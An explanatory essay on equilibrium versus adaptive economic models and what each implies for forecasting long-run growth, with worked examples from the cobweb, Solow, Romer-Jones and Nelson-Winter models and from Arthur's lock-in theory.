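# Equilibrium and Adaptive Models of the Economy, and What They Mean for Forecasting Growth

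## What the two kinds of model assume

An economic model is a simplified account of an economy, in equations or computer code, used to work out what would happen under stated conditions. Growth forecasts usually rest on one, and the models fall into two broad families. In equilibrium models, households and firms make the best choices they can, their expectations are consistent with one another, and prices balance supply and demand. Most textbook growth theory and the standard models of central banks work this way. Adaptive models drop those requirements. Their households and firms follow rules of thumb, learn from results, copy one another and invent things, and the economist tracks what happens step by step. Economists have argued over the two approaches for more than a century, and a fair part of the disagreement comes from confusion over the word "equilibrium".

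### Four meanings of equilibrium

*Non-Equilibrium Economics* (Bouchaud, 2026), a review by a physicist who works in finance, separates three senses of "equilibrium". In mechanical equilibrium nothing moves, like a ball at rest in a bowl. In statistical equilibrium everything may move, but the probability distribution stays the same from day to day, as with the speeds of air molecules in a sealed room. In economic equilibrium people do the best they can given their expectations, those expectations are consistent with one another, and markets clear, meaning the amount offered for sale equals the amount people want to buy. Growth theory also uses the word for the balanced growth path, on which output, capital and consumption per person grow at the same constant rate.

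An economy can change greatly over time and still be in economic equilibrium. The physicist Doyne Farmer and the economist John Geanakoplos explain in *The virtues and vices of equilibrium and the future of financial economics* (2008) that this holds so long as the people in the economy fully understand how it changes. Suppose that better machines raise output per worker by 2 per cent a year. Everyone expects this, firms build factories to match, and wages rise just enough that everyone who wants work at the going wage finds it. This economy is in economic equilibrium while it grows, and it is also on a balanced growth path.

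An economy can also be in equilibrium in one sense but not in another. A country short of machines may grow fast at first and more slowly as it accumulates them. If its people foresee the slowdown and markets clear throughout, the country is in economic equilibrium but not on a balanced growth path. In an industry where firms constantly rise and fail, the distribution of firm sizes is in statistical equilibrium if the proportions of small and large firms never change. This is true even if the owners who went bankrupt had misjudged their chances.

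Equilibrium models can be tested by checking whether people's expectations turn out right on average, whether markets clear, and how long both take after a disturbance. Two centuries of growth and the constant turnover of firms are consistent with these models. Steady growth doesn't confirm them, though, because the growth rate could also stay constant if many people's plans were mistaken but their errors cancelled out.

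*Fundamental and Real-World Challenges in Economics* (2010) breaks the equilibrium idea into four hypotheses: an equilibrium exists, there is only one, the economy returns to it after a disturbance, and the return is instantaneous. The last is easy to overlook, and one can doubt it while accepting the others. Farmer and Geanakoplos compare the problem to a cold can of beer in a warm room. Equilibrium physics gives the beer's final temperature, but the time it takes to warm up depends on a separate law of heat flow. Economics has no accepted counterpart to that law, and both authors consider this a serious gap because without one nobody can tell when the equilibrium answer applies.

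### Inside the models

The best-known equilibrium model in policy work is the DSGE (dynamic stochastic general equilibrium) model. It is dynamic because today's choices depend on what people expect in the future, and stochastic because random shocks from outside the model affect the economy. "General equilibrium" means that the model solves for all its markets together. *Policy Analysis Using DSGE Models* (Sbordone, Tambalotti and colleagues, 2010) presents a small example from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York with three main variables: inflation, output growth and the short-term interest rate. A single household represents the whole US population and chooses how much to work, spend and save to maximize its lifetime satisfaction. Firms set prices, the central bank sets the interest rate, and markets clear in every period.

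The household knows which shocks might occur and how probable each one is, but not which ones will occur. It also understands the modelled economy as well as the economist who built the model. This assumption, called rational expectations, means that within the model, forecasts are right on average given what people know. All booms and recessions then begin with a shock. For instance, if households suddenly care more about the future, they save more and spend less, and output falls. Without shocks, the modelled economy would follow a perfectly predictable path.

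Some common complaints about DSGE models apply only to particular versions. The models need not assume a single household. Arthur, a critic of the approach, notes in *Foundations of Complexity Economics* (2021) that equilibrium models may also contain several types of agent or a distribution of them. Sbordone and colleagues concede that their assumption of smoothly working financial markets can fail badly, as it did in 2008, and they describe efforts to add a proper financial sector to the models. Even with these changes, the models require people's best choices and expectations to be consistent with one another.

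Adaptive models start from the idea of a complex adaptive system, in which many interacting parts change their behaviour in response to the results they jointly produce. *Co-Adaptation and the Emergence of Structure* stresses the feedback this involves, since each agent adjusts to surroundings that consist partly of other agents, who are adjusting at the same time. A traffic example from Arthur (2013), in *Complexity economics*, shows why this can matter. One can calculate an equilibrium speed for any density of cars, but the calculation leaves out the jams that can form on a crowded road. When a driver gets distracted and brakes, the cars behind bunch up and slow further, and a jam can travel backwards without an accident having caused it.

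The agents in such models usually have bounded rationality, a term that goes back to Herbert Simon. He argued in the 1950s that real decision-makers use rules of thumb. According to *Statistical Model Checking of the Island Model* (2026), he also argued that they look for an option that is good enough. Arthur dislikes the term because it suggests that people leave some of their reasoning power unused. An investor in a new technology may not know how well it will work, how governments will regulate it or who will enter the market with a rival product. Arthur argues that there is no best choice in that position, so even a perfect reasoner could not find one.

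An agent-based model simulates such agents on a computer. As Farmer explains in *Quantitative agent-based models* (2025), the modeller lists the households, firms or banks that matter, gives each a way of making decisions, writes the markets and institutions into software, and lets the agents interact over time. A house seller in such a model might look up recent sales of similar houses, ask about 5 per cent more, and cut the price by about 10 per cent whenever a month or so passes without a sale. This need not be the best strategy. The simulation may settle into an equilibrium, but the modeller does not impose one. It may also produce endogenous fluctuations, which are rises and falls not caused by an outside shock. In a model of bank borrowing that Farmer helped to build, asset prices can climb and crash even without outside shocks.

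This freedom means that a modeller could pick, from endless possible rules of thumb, the ones that give the desired result. Optimisation leaves less room for this because behaviour follows once the modeller has chosen people's goals and constraints. Arthur acknowledges the objection but replies that it is no reason to return to unrealistic behaviour. Farmer more practically suggests taking the rules from surveys, laboratory experiments or records of actual decisions, or letting the agents learn them. People may also abandon their old rules when a policy changes, a problem economists call the Lucas critique after Robert Lucas. Letting agents learn partly addresses this, unlike fitting rules once to old data.

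### A market that can miss its equilibrium

The cobweb model, which dates from the 1930s, shows how a market can have an equilibrium without reaching it. Farmers must plant a season before they sell, and they decide how much to plant by assuming that last season's price will continue. Suppose buyers demand Q = 12 − P, where P is this season's price and Q is the quantity, and farmers supply 0.5 times last season's price. If the price stays the same from season to season, supply equals demand when 12 − P = 0.5P, so the equilibrium price is 8 and the quantity is 4.

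If the price starts at 10, farmers bring 5 units to market, and buyers will take all 5 only at a price of 7. Farmers then bring 3.5 units, and the price rises to 8.5. Each season the gap between the price and 8 changes sign and shrinks by half.

Suppose instead that farmers react more strongly and supply 1.2 times last season's price minus 5.6. The equilibrium is still a price of 8 and a quantity of 4. But starting from 10, the price falls to 5.6, jumps to 10.88 and drops to 4.54, because each gap from the equilibrium price is 1.2 times the one before.

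| Season | Supply is 0.5 × last price | Supply is 1.2 × last price − 5.6 | Supply is 1.2 × expected price − 5.6, with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 7 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 10.88 | 8.24 |
| 3 | 7.75 | 4.54 | 7.98 |
| 4 | 8.13 | 12 | 8.00 |
| 5 | 7.94 | 3.2 | 8.00 |

The gaps cannot grow forever. After the price of 4.54, the formula gives a negative crop, so farmers plant nothing and the price rises to 12, the most anyone will pay. It then alternates between 12 and 3.2. QuantEcon's *The Cobweb Model*, a teaching text, derives a similar lasting cycle from a curved supply line. When supply and demand are straight lines, prices converge if supply responds to price less strongly than demand does, diverge if it responds more strongly, and swing back and forth by the same amount indefinitely if the two responses are equal (Poitras 2023, *Cobweb Theory, Market Stability,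 and Price Expectations*).

The market clears in every season of the table because farmers sell the whole crop. It is out of economic equilibrium because their expectations are wrong. They planted for a price of 10 and sold at 5.6. In the last column, farmers react just as strongly but expect the average of last season's price and their own previous forecast, so the price settles at 8 within a few seasons. Farmers with rational expectations would plan for 8 from the start.

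Economists took the possibility of instability seriously. Henry Moore, a pioneer of statistical economics, estimated supply and demand for American potatoes in 1925 and thought that a disturbed market would return to equilibrium. Umberto Ricci pointed out in 1930 that Moore's estimates implied growing swings, although a slight change in the supply curve was enough to stop them from growing. *The Cobweb Theorem* (Ezekiel, 1938) works through the cases in which swings shrink, grow or continue at the same size, and concludes that even perfect competition does not guarantee that an economy will use all its resources.

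The model was less successful as a description of real farmers, and Poitras recounts the objections. Traders can store many goods when they are cheap. In the cases that fail to converge, producers' losses exceed their profits, so they could not carry on. Ronald Coase and Ronald Fowler studied British pig farming in 1935 and found that breeders tended to act on changes in profitability at once, without the lag that the theory needs. Later evidence also failed to show the negative link between price and production that the simple model predicts. The arithmetic proves that a market may never reach equilibrium, but it does not show how often this happens in real markets.

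### Where the two traditions came from

Léon Walras, who helped found equilibrium theory in the 1870s, saw that it had to explain how an economy reaches equilibrium, and he proposed a process of groping. Prices would rise where demand exceeded supply and fall where it was less than supply, until every market cleared. In 1954 Kenneth Arrow, Gerard Debreu and Lionel McKenzie proved that under certain conditions an equilibrium exists for a whole economy, but they did not prove that groping leads to it. Farmer and Geanakoplos report that later analysis showed that groping can send prices round in a cycle instead of bringing them to equilibrium.

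Joseph Schumpeter objected to a more basic assumption, that economic life is essentially passive and merely adapts to outside influences. Walras had told him this in a conversation in 1909, and three years later Schumpeter replied in print that innovation is "a source of energy within the economic system" which would upset any equilibrium the economy reached. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter later built formal models of growth on this idea. Critics had long kept the old theory because nothing as complete could replace it. In 1959 Simon, whom *Why do we need agent-based macroeconomics?* quotes at length, expected the digital computer to change that.

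In the 1960s and 1970s, disequilibrium economists studied what happens when prices adjust too slowly to clear markets. People then face limits on quantity, so a worker may not find a job at the going wage, or a firm may not sell all it makes. Two kinds of unemployment follow. Higher public spending helps when firms lack customers, but it does little for jobs when goods are already scarce and firms still do not hire. In Bouchaud's sympathetic account, economists dropped this work because the mathematics became unmanageable beyond two markets and fashion turned towards optimising agents, not because the facts refuted it. Related research on how prices approach equilibrium, which Franklin Fisher's book on disequilibrium reviewed, also ran into trouble, and Farmer and Geanakoplos blame the strong and detailed assumptions it needed.

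Complexity economics, the main field for adaptive models today, developed at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico. In 1987 ten economists and ten natural scientists met there for ten days to discuss whether the world economy could be understood as an evolving complex system. Arthur, who named the field in 1999, became one of its leading theorists. In the *Introduction* to the institute's fourth volume on the subject, Mealy, Bednar and colleagues now define the field by the large-scale patterns that emerge when many diverse agents interact, and they put more weight on data than the founders could. Axtell and Farmer (2025), in *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance*, count the understanding of housing markets and of risks to the whole financial system among the field's achievements. Beinhocker and Bednar's *Complexity and Paradigm Change in Economics*, in the same Santa Fe volume, argues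 that the approach could help build a new paradigm for economics. Bouchaud, who is more guarded, says the models show that crises can arise from within an economy but have no "smoking gun", meaning a precise prediction that the data unambiguously confirm. Bouchaud would still put the burden of proof on those who defend equilibrium models.

Arthur claims that equilibrium economics is a special case of a more general economics. An equilibrium theorist looks for behaviour that nobody would have reason to change, given the results it produces. Arthur asks how people react to whatever results their behaviour produces, and one possibility among many is that nobody changes what they do. In the cobweb market, for example, the rule gives the next price after any price, and 8 is the equilibrium because the next price after it is also 8.

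It is hard to dispute that equilibrium is logically a special case, but that does not settle which kind of model to use. Finding the equilibrium price of 8 required only the supply and demand curves. Tracing the price's path also required a rule for what farmers expect, and a wrong rule gives a wrong path. An economy may also spend most of its time in equilibrium. Arthur thinks it does not, because uncertainty keeps people experimenting and each new technology creates openings for others, but he accepts equilibrium as a useful first approximation where problems are well defined and conditions fairly static. The distinction between the two camps is also partly a matter of labels. Some mainstream models treat a fluctuating economy as an equilibrium as long as the statistical process behind the fluctuations stays the same, and Arthur counts those models as nonequilibrium economics in disguise.

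## How equilibrium models explain growth

Equilibrium growth theorists first explained how an economy accumulates capital (its machines, buildings and equipment) and later explained where new technology comes from. Robert Solow's model of capital dates from 1956. The models of invention in general use today date from around 1990, although a few economists came close to them in the 1960s. All these models start from a formula for what an economy can produce.

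### Production functions and substitution

A production function gives the output an economy can make from any amounts of capital and labour. Economists usually assume constant returns to scale, so that twice the factories with twice the workers make twice as much. They also assume diminishing returns to each input on its own, so that a second computer helps an office worker less than the first.

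How fast returns diminish depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose the cost of using capital falls by 1 per cent relative to wages. If firms then use 1 per cent more capital per worker, the elasticity is 1, and if they use 0.5 per cent more, it is 0.5. Trammell and Korinek's (2020) survey of growth models, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, gives bicycle frames and wheels as an example of zero elasticity, since extra wheels are useless without frames.

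When the elasticity is below one, a scarce input limits total output. The table shows this for an economy with a fixed number of workers, where capital owners initially receive a third of all income.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 8 times the capital | Output with 1,000 times the capital |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 1.50 times |
| 1 | 2 times | 10 times |
| 2 | 2.59 times | 126 times |

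Trammell and Korinek report that estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, from a variety of times and settings, lie well below one. Growth theorists nevertheless often use an elasticity of exactly one, because it makes the algebra easy and keeps capital's share of income constant, roughly as it has been in rich countries, at about a third. An elasticity of one gives the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = K^a × (AL)^(1 − a), where Y is output, K capital, L labour and A the level of technology. The exponent a is capital's share of income if firms pay for each unit of an input what one more unit would add to output.

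### Capital in the Solow model

The leading growth model of the early 1950s, by Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar, assumed that firms used capital and labour in fixed proportions. Such an economy stayed in balance only if its saving happened to suit the growth of its workforce. The slightest departure led to growing unemployment or a growing stock of idle machinery. Solow, in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*, kept the model's other assumptions but let firms substitute capital for labour, which removed this instability. Trevor Swan, an Australian economist, published the essentials of the same model in the same year, as Solow acknowledged half a century later (quoted in Dimand and Spencer, 2009, *Trevor Swan and the Neoclassical Growth Model*).

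In the version that economists now teach, people save a fixed share s of output, the workforce grows at rate n, technology improves at rate g, and a share d of the capital stock wears out each year. (Solow measured output after depreciation, so d does not appear in his equations.) The easiest quantity to follow is x, the capital stock divided by a year's output. Saving adds sY to capital and wear removes dK, so capital grows at the rate s/x − d. The workforce, adjusted for better technology, grows at n + g. When capital grows 1 per cent faster than that, output also rises somewhat, and x goes up by only 1 − a per cent. Putting these together gives

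change in x per year = (1 − a) × [s − (n + g + d)x].

The change is zero when x = s/(n + g + d), which is the steady state. The economy is then on its balanced growth path, with capital and output growing at n + g and output per person growing at g. If x is below its steady-state value, it rises, and if it is above that value, it falls. The right-hand side of the equation equals (1 − a)(n + g + d) times the remaining distance to the steady state, so the gap shrinks at the rate (1 − a)(n + g + d). If a = 1/3, n = 1 per cent, g = 2 per cent and d = 5 per cent, this rate is 5.3 per cent a year, and half of the gap closes in about 13 years and nine-tenths in about 43.

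Now suppose that people in this economy raise their saving from 20 to 25 per cent of income and keep it there.

| Years after the change | Capital divided by annual output | Output compared with the old path | Growth of output per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | the same | 2.67% |
| 13 | 2.81 | 6.1% higher | 2.30% |
| 26 | 2.97 | 9.0% higher | 2.14% |
| 52 | 3.09 | 11.1% higher | 2.03% |
| Long run | 3.13 | 11.8% higher | 2.00% |

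The long-run gain is about 12 per cent because, with a = 1/3, output for a given workforce and technology varies with the square root of x, and x rises by a quarter. Consumption immediately drops by 6 per cent, takes some 15 years to regain its old path and ends up about 5 per cent above it. Growth eventually returns to 2 per cent because each additional machine adds less output than the one before, while every machine wears out at the same rate. A teaching text from Reed College notes that many economists find it counterintuitive that saving cannot affect long-run growth, though the facts do not obviously contradict it.

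The 13 years measure how fast capital builds up in an economy whose markets always clear, not how long a market takes to clear after a disturbance. Solow assumed that wages adjust at once and that everyone has work. The historians of economics Boianovsky and Hoover point out that his treatment of saving depends on these assumptions, since saving automatically becomes investment only if planned saving and planned investment always match. Solow openly called his model "full employment economics" and wrote that no credible theory of investment could rest on perfect foresight.

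Solow also showed that, with a differently shaped production function, an economy can have two stable balanced growth paths, one poor and one rich. The starting amount of capital determines which one the economy approaches. In another of his examples, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is two. If people in that economy save enough, capital and output per head grow without limit even if technology doesn't improve.

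### Growth from ideas

In Solow's model, long-run growth in output per person equals g, a number the modeller supplies. Paul Romer set out to explain that number. He argued that technology consists of ideas, and that ideas are nonrival, meaning any number of people can use the same one at once. *Paul Romer* (Jones, 2019), a review of his work by the economist Charles Jones, contrasts computers with software. One more computer makes one worker more productive, but the code for the first spreadsheet could make any number of workers more productive.

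Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, gives the example of a firm that makes disk drives. The firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte drive, and a factory with 100 workers then makes 100,000 drives a year. A second factory with another 100 workers doubles production without any more design work. If the firm had also spent twice as long on the design and got a 30-megabyte drive, the two factories would produce three times the original amount of storage. So doubling all the inputs, including ideas, more than doubles output.

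Perfect competition cannot support a firm that must pay to design a new drive, because it would push the price down to the cost of making one more. That price covers the factory and the workers but not the design. In Romer's model, inventors therefore hold patents and charge more than their production costs. Skilled people move between research and manufacturing until both pay the same, and firms bid up the price of a patent until it equals the present value of the profits it will earn. Supply equals demand in every market, but this equilibrium is not the best possible outcome because too few people do research. Patents do not reward inventors for what later researchers learn from their inventions, and inventors receive only part of what a new product is worth to its users.

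The growth rate in Romer's model comes from one equation, in which ideas grow at the rate θR, where R is the amount of research and θ is its productivity. A constant amount of research gives constant growth, and doubling that amount doubles the growth rate. A research subsidy can therefore raise the growth rate permanently, whereas higher saving in Solow's model raises it only temporarily. Romer acknowledged that unbounded growth is "more like an assumption than a result of the model".

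The assumption did not fit the evidence well. The number of researchers had risen enormously but growth had not sped up, so Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, proposed a modified model to fit both facts. Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two colleagues later found that it took 18 times as much research by the 2010s as in the early 1970s to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years. Across the cases they studied, the growth from a given amount of research typically fell by about 5 per cent a year.

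In the form that Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, gives it, the modified model has output per person proportional to A^σ, where A is the stock of ideas, and

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ / A^β.

For this rate to stay constant, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow equally fast. If a fixed share of the population does research, R grows with the population at rate n, so λn must equal β times the growth rate of A. The stock of ideas therefore grows at λn/β, and

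long-run growth of output per person = λσn/β.

The parameter σ measures how much a larger stock of ideas raises output. λ allows for duplicated effort, and is below one if doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the flow of ideas. β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find, and is zero in Romer's model. θ no longer appears, so more productive research raises the level of output but not its long-run growth. Putting more people into research has the same effect. If λ = 1, σ = 1 and β = 3, which is roughly what Jones finds for the whole US economy, doubling the share of researchers eventually raises output per worker by 26 per cent. In Romer's equation, it would permanently double the growth rate.

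With those values and a population growing at 1 per cent a year, long-run growth is only a third of a per cent, far below the actual US rate of 2 per cent. Jones explains the difference by attributing only about a fifth of US growth since 1950 to population growth. The rest came from more schooling, a better allocation of talent and other resources, and a rising share of people in research, none of which can go on increasing indefinitely. The model implies that these temporary forces can dominate for this long. Near the balanced growth path, the gap between the growth rate of ideas and its long-run value shrinks at a rate of λn a year, so with the same numbers it takes about 70 years to halve. In a lecture also called *The past and future of economic growth*, Jones mentions an early paper that solved three growth models numerically and likewise found that transitions can last a very long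 time.

The formula applies to the world as a whole, since countries such as Luxembourg and Kenya use ideas from everywhere. Standard models of this kind imply that living standards would stop rising if the world's population shrank, a result that Jones summarises in *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*. The weakest point is probably the assumption that β stays constant, which Jones sees no obvious reason to expect. He compares ideas to diamonds in a mine, where rich veins may alternate with poor ones.

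### Creative destruction inside an equilibrium

New products in Romer's model never make old ones obsolete, which he conceded was unrealistic. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, built a model in which new products do make old ones obsolete. According to a VoxEU column on their work (2025), they submitted the paper to a journal in 1987, and it was published five years later.

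Each innovation in the model improves on an existing product. The innovator takes over the market and earns a monopoly profit until a rival improves the product again, and firms allow for this risk when deciding whether to invest in research. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a profit of $10 million a year is worth $200 million if it lasts for ever. With a 15 per cent chance each year of losing it to a rival, it is worth only $10 million/(0.05 + 0.15), or $50 million. More research by other firms shortens the expected life of every monopoly and so makes research less attractive. In equilibrium, firms do just enough research for the expected reward to cover the cost.

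Growth then depends on how large innovations are and how often they come. If each raises productivity by 10 per cent and one arrives every five years on average, growth averages about 2 per cent a year. The working paper *A Model of Growth Through Creative Destruction* (Aghion and Howitt, 1990) describes a single balanced growth equilibrium in which output follows a random walk with an upward drift, so growth is uneven and only its average rate is constant. Unlike Romer, Aghion and Howitt also find that there might be too much research, because an innovator counts all the profit it captures as a gain, though part of it is the previous firm's loss.

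In Aghion and Howitt's model, every monopolist expects to be overtaken eventually, but the economy is still in equilibrium because markets clear and investors knew the odds when they invested. A bankruptcy therefore doesn't show that the owner misjudged the risk. Aghion and Howitt kept Schumpeter's mechanism but dropped his conclusion that innovation would upset any equilibrium. This required them to assume that investors in a new technology know the odds, which Arthur denies.

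### What the approach does well

Solow began his 1956 paper by writing that "All theory depends on assumptions which are not quite true". He went on to say that the assumptions to worry about are those the results depend on. These are fairly easy to find in small, explicit models. Solow traced the knife-edge of the Harrod-Domar model to fixed proportions, and Jones traced the failure of Romer's prediction to the assumption that β is zero. Economists can rarely trace a problem to one assumption this clearly in a simulation with dozens of behavioural rules.

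Other people can also check the logic line by line. In 2017, Jones, Aghion and Ben Jones circulated a paper on artificial intelligence and growth. Its proof of one example contained an error, which Trammell found and corrected six years later. In January 2026, Jones posted a more elegant proof that he credited to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.

The models also let economists change one factor while holding the others fixed. No country has ever changed only its saving rate, so economists cannot directly observe the effect of saving alone. In the Solow model, five numbers determine that effect, and a sceptic can change any of them and recalculate. In models where households choose how much to save, behaviour can also respond to a new policy, which partly answers the Lucas critique.

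A model can be easy to follow and still be wrong. Solow's model, for example, has simple algebra but could be wrong about how quickly wages adjust.

### What a forecast from such a model amounts to

A growth model gives a conditional forecast of how output will grow if the equations hold and the inputs follow certain paths. A war, for example, might leave a country with half its steady-state ratio of capital to output. With the parameters used earlier and a saving rate of 20 per cent, the Solow model implies that the country's output per person would grow by 4.7 per cent a year at first and by 59 per cent in total over 13 years, compared with 30 per cent for a country already on its balanced growth path. The forecast includes no recessions because markets in the model always clear.

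Over longer periods the result depends mostly on g. Fifty years of technical progress at 2 per cent a year multiply output per person by 2.7, and fifty years at 1 per cent multiply it by 1.6. The 12 per cent from extra saving is minor by comparison. A fifty-year forecast from the Solow model is therefore largely a forecast of technical progress made outside the model. In Jones's model the forecaster supplies figures for population, schooling and the share of people in research, and must also assume that β will stay at its past value.

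In *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, Fernald and Jones (2014) attributed more than three-quarters of growth since 1950 to rising education and research intensity. They concluded that US growth was likely to slow "at some point", though the rise of China and India might delay this for a few decades. In *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, Jones (2023) again stressed that many of the sources of past growth were temporary. The model implies that growth will slow, but the timing depends on how long research and schooling keep expanding around the world, which the model takes as given.

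## How evolutionary models explain growth

In evolutionary models, firms keep to familiar methods, search for better ones without knowing what they will find, and grow or shrink according to how profitable their methods are. Aghion and Howitt, by contrast, assume that investors in a new technology know the odds. Most evolutionary models follow the pattern set by Nelson and Winter's *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982).

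### One period in Nelson and Winter's model

All the firms in the model make the same product. Each has a stock of capital and a set of routines, which are its habitual ways of producing, investing and searching. A production technique is defined by the labour and capital it needs to make one unit of output. A firm can change its ratio of labour to capital only by changing its technique.

Suppose that output sells for 1 per unit, labour costs 1 per unit, and a firm needs 0.7 units of labour and 2 units of capital to make one unit of output a year. After wages, each unit of output leaves 0.3, a return of 15 per cent on capital. In *Evolutionary Theorizing on Economic Growth*, Silverberg and Verspagen (1995) describe a model in which firms search for another technique only if their return is below 16 per cent, an arbitrary figure that stands for Simon's "good enough". This firm therefore searches,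 and chance determines whether it looks for an undiscovered technique or tries to copy a rival. It is more likely to discover techniques close to its own, and more likely to copy those that account for much of the industry's output. If it finds a technique, it estimates the return, with some error, and switches only if the estimate is higher than its present return.

The firm pays a fixed share of its profit to its owners and invests the rest. If this investment does not cover wear and tear, the firm's capital shrinks. An outsider that discovers a technique promising a return of more than 16 per cent has a one in four chance of entering the market. The wage depends on the firms' total demand for labour. The next period then begins.

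This process can raise wages and capital per worker together, as has happened in rich countries. Nelson (1995) explains how in *Recent Evolutionary Theorizing About Economic Change*. A successful innovator earns more, expands and hires. If this hiring outweighs the labour that the innovation saves, wages rise, and techniques that use more capital and less labour become more attractive. Suppose the firm above finds such a technique, which needs 0.6 units of labour and 2.7 of capital. At a wage of 1, it would return 14.8 per cent, less than the firm's current technique, so the firm rejects it. At a wage of 1.1, the new technique returns 12.6 per cent and the old one only 11.5 per cent, so a firm that finds the new technique at that wage will adopt it. Capital per worker rises even though the model has no production function.

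Nelson and Winter fitted their model to the early twentieth-century US economy and compared 16 simulation runs with Solow's data on output, capital, labour and wages. The runs matched the broad patterns in the data. Technical progress was slower in runs where firms could find only techniques close to their own, or where they paid out more of their profits.

The model assumes that firms never learn to search better, which is hard to defend over several decades. Windrum (2004), in *Neo-Schumpeterian Simulation Models*, describes a later version by Murat Yildizoglu in which some firms adjust their research spending based on their own and their rivals' results. Those firms tended to take over the market.

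### Growth by selection

Output per worker can rise without any invention if the better firms take a larger share of the market. Evolutionary economists often describe this with the replicator equation, which Ronald Fisher introduced in 1930 to model natural selection:

change in a firm's share = its share × (its fitness − average fitness).

Fitness can stand for a firm's profitability, prices or productivity, and the average weights each firm by its share. Suppose firm A makes 20 per cent more per worker than firm B, so their fitnesses are 1.2 and 1, and A starts with a fifth of the industry's workers. Average fitness is then 1.04, and in the first year A's share rises by 0.2 × (1.2 − 1.04), or 3.2 percentage points.

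| Year | Firm A's share | Average output per worker (firm B = 100) | Growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 104.0 | 0.62% |
| 1 | 23.2% | 104.6 | 0.68% |
| 2 | 26.8% | 105.4 | 0.74% |
| 3 | 30.7% | 106.1 | 0.80% |
| 10 | 64.0% | 112.8 | 0.82% |
| 20 | 93.8% | 118.8 | 0.20% |

Neither firm improves, yet the average grows by as much as 0.9 per cent a year when the two are about the same size. Fisher proved that if each competitor's fitness is constant, average fitness rises at a rate equal to the variance of fitness, a measure of how much the competitors differ. Productivity should therefore grow faster in an industry whose firms use techniques of very uneven quality than in one where the best technique already dominates. Growth stops when A has the whole market, so lasting growth needs a supply of new techniques.

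The equation probably overstates how efficient markets are, because customers do not know every product on offer. Modellers often add a parameter that slows selection.

### New technologies from old ones

Nelson and Winter's firms search a fixed list of techniques that the modeller wrote. *Combinatorial Evolution* (2025) sets out Arthur's theory of where new techniques come from. People create new technologies by combining existing ones, and the results become building blocks for further technologies. A laser printer, for example, joins a laser and a computer to the drum of a photocopier. Arthur distinguishes this from Darwin's variation and selection; no series of small changes to a typewriter would have led to a laser printer.

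Ten technologies can form 45 different pairs, and a hundred can form 4,950. This growth in possible combinations might offset the tendency of ideas to become harder to find. But most combinations are useless, and finding the good ones takes work, so the number of pairs does not determine a growth rate. Arthur acknowledged in *The Structure of Invention* (2007) that invention varies greatly from one historical case to another. The theory explains why a technology cannot appear before its components, but a forecaster would also need to know how quickly people find combinations that work.

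### Increasing returns and early luck

In the replicator example, the better firm always wins because its fitness is constant. But many technologies become more attractive as more people adopt them. Engineers learn from aircraft that are already flying, and a telephone is more useful when other people have one. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, studied how people choose between two technologies with this property, called increasing returns.

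Suppose people arrive one at a time, in random order, to replace old equipment. Half prefer technology A and half prefer B. Each person values the preferred technology at 19 and the other at 10, and every earlier adopter adds 2 to a technology's value. At first everyone follows their own taste. But once A is five adopters ahead, its lead is worth 10 points, which outweighs the 9-point preference of those who like B, so everyone chooses A from then on. With these numbers, one of the two gets five ahead after 25 adopters on average, and each is equally likely to win. If earlier adopters instead reduced a technology's value, as when hydroelectric plants use up the best dam sites, any lead would tend to shrink and the two would share the market.

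The better technology may not win. Suppose everyone has the same tastes, A is worth 10 plus 0.1 for each earlier adopter, and B is worth 8 plus 0.5 for each. The first person chooses A, and so does everyone after, though B would be worth more than A if each had six earlier adopters. This happens even though each person picks the technology that is worth more at the time. Arthur adds in the published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), that rational expectations about others' choices can make this lock-in worse.

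An urn of coloured balls shows path dependence in its simplest form, and Hand teaches it with a spreadsheet in *History Matters*. The urn starts with one red and one blue ball. Each turn, a player draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. After two draws, the urn is equally likely to contain one, two or three red balls out of four. Every possible mix remains equally likely after any number of draws, so the red share may settle anywhere between 0 and 1.

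The early draws largely determine where the share of red balls settles. If the first two balls drawn are red, red ends up with the majority seven times out of eight. Once the urn holds a thousand balls, a single draw changes the share by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

In Arthur's model one technology eventually wins every new customer, but in the urn both colours almost always keep a lasting share. An early lead therefore need not end in monopoly, and the outcome depends on how strongly the lead attracts the next customer. *A Diagnostic for Lock-in* (Kattuman and Lewis, 2007) uses a similar urn to re-examine the common claim that a small lead puts a firm on course for monopoly.

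Economists disagree about how much this matters in practice. In the 1890s, for example, petrol cars competed with steam and electric ones. Nelson describes one account in which petrol got ahead partly by luck, and the money from that lead then funded better engines, filling stations and the search for oil. Others reply that steam and battery cars had serious limitations and that petrol would have won anyway. In some industries no single design takes over. In pharmaceuticals, for instance, patients differ too much for one medicine to suit everyone.

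### Innovation and demand in one model

Equilibrium growth models and early evolutionary models mostly left out the possibility of firms not finding enough customers. In *Schumpeter meeting Keynes*, Dosi, Fagiolo and Roventini (2010) built an agent-based model in which innovation and demand affect each other. It has 50 firms that make machines, 200 that use them to make consumer goods, a workforce and a government.

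Machine makers spend 4 per cent of their previous sales on research and divide it equally between innovation and copying. More spending improves the chance of getting a new design, but the design is a random draw that may be up to 15 per cent better or worse than the current one. Consumer-goods firms expect to sell what they sold last period. They order machines if they need more capacity, or if a new machine would pay back its price within three periods. They compare only the suppliers whose brochures they have received. Customers shift towards firms with low prices and few unfilled orders, following a version of the replicator equation. Wages follow productivity and do not move to clear the labour market, so there is usually unemployment. Workers spend all their income. In the standard version, the government taxes at a rate of 10 per cent and pays the unemployed 40 per cent of the wage.

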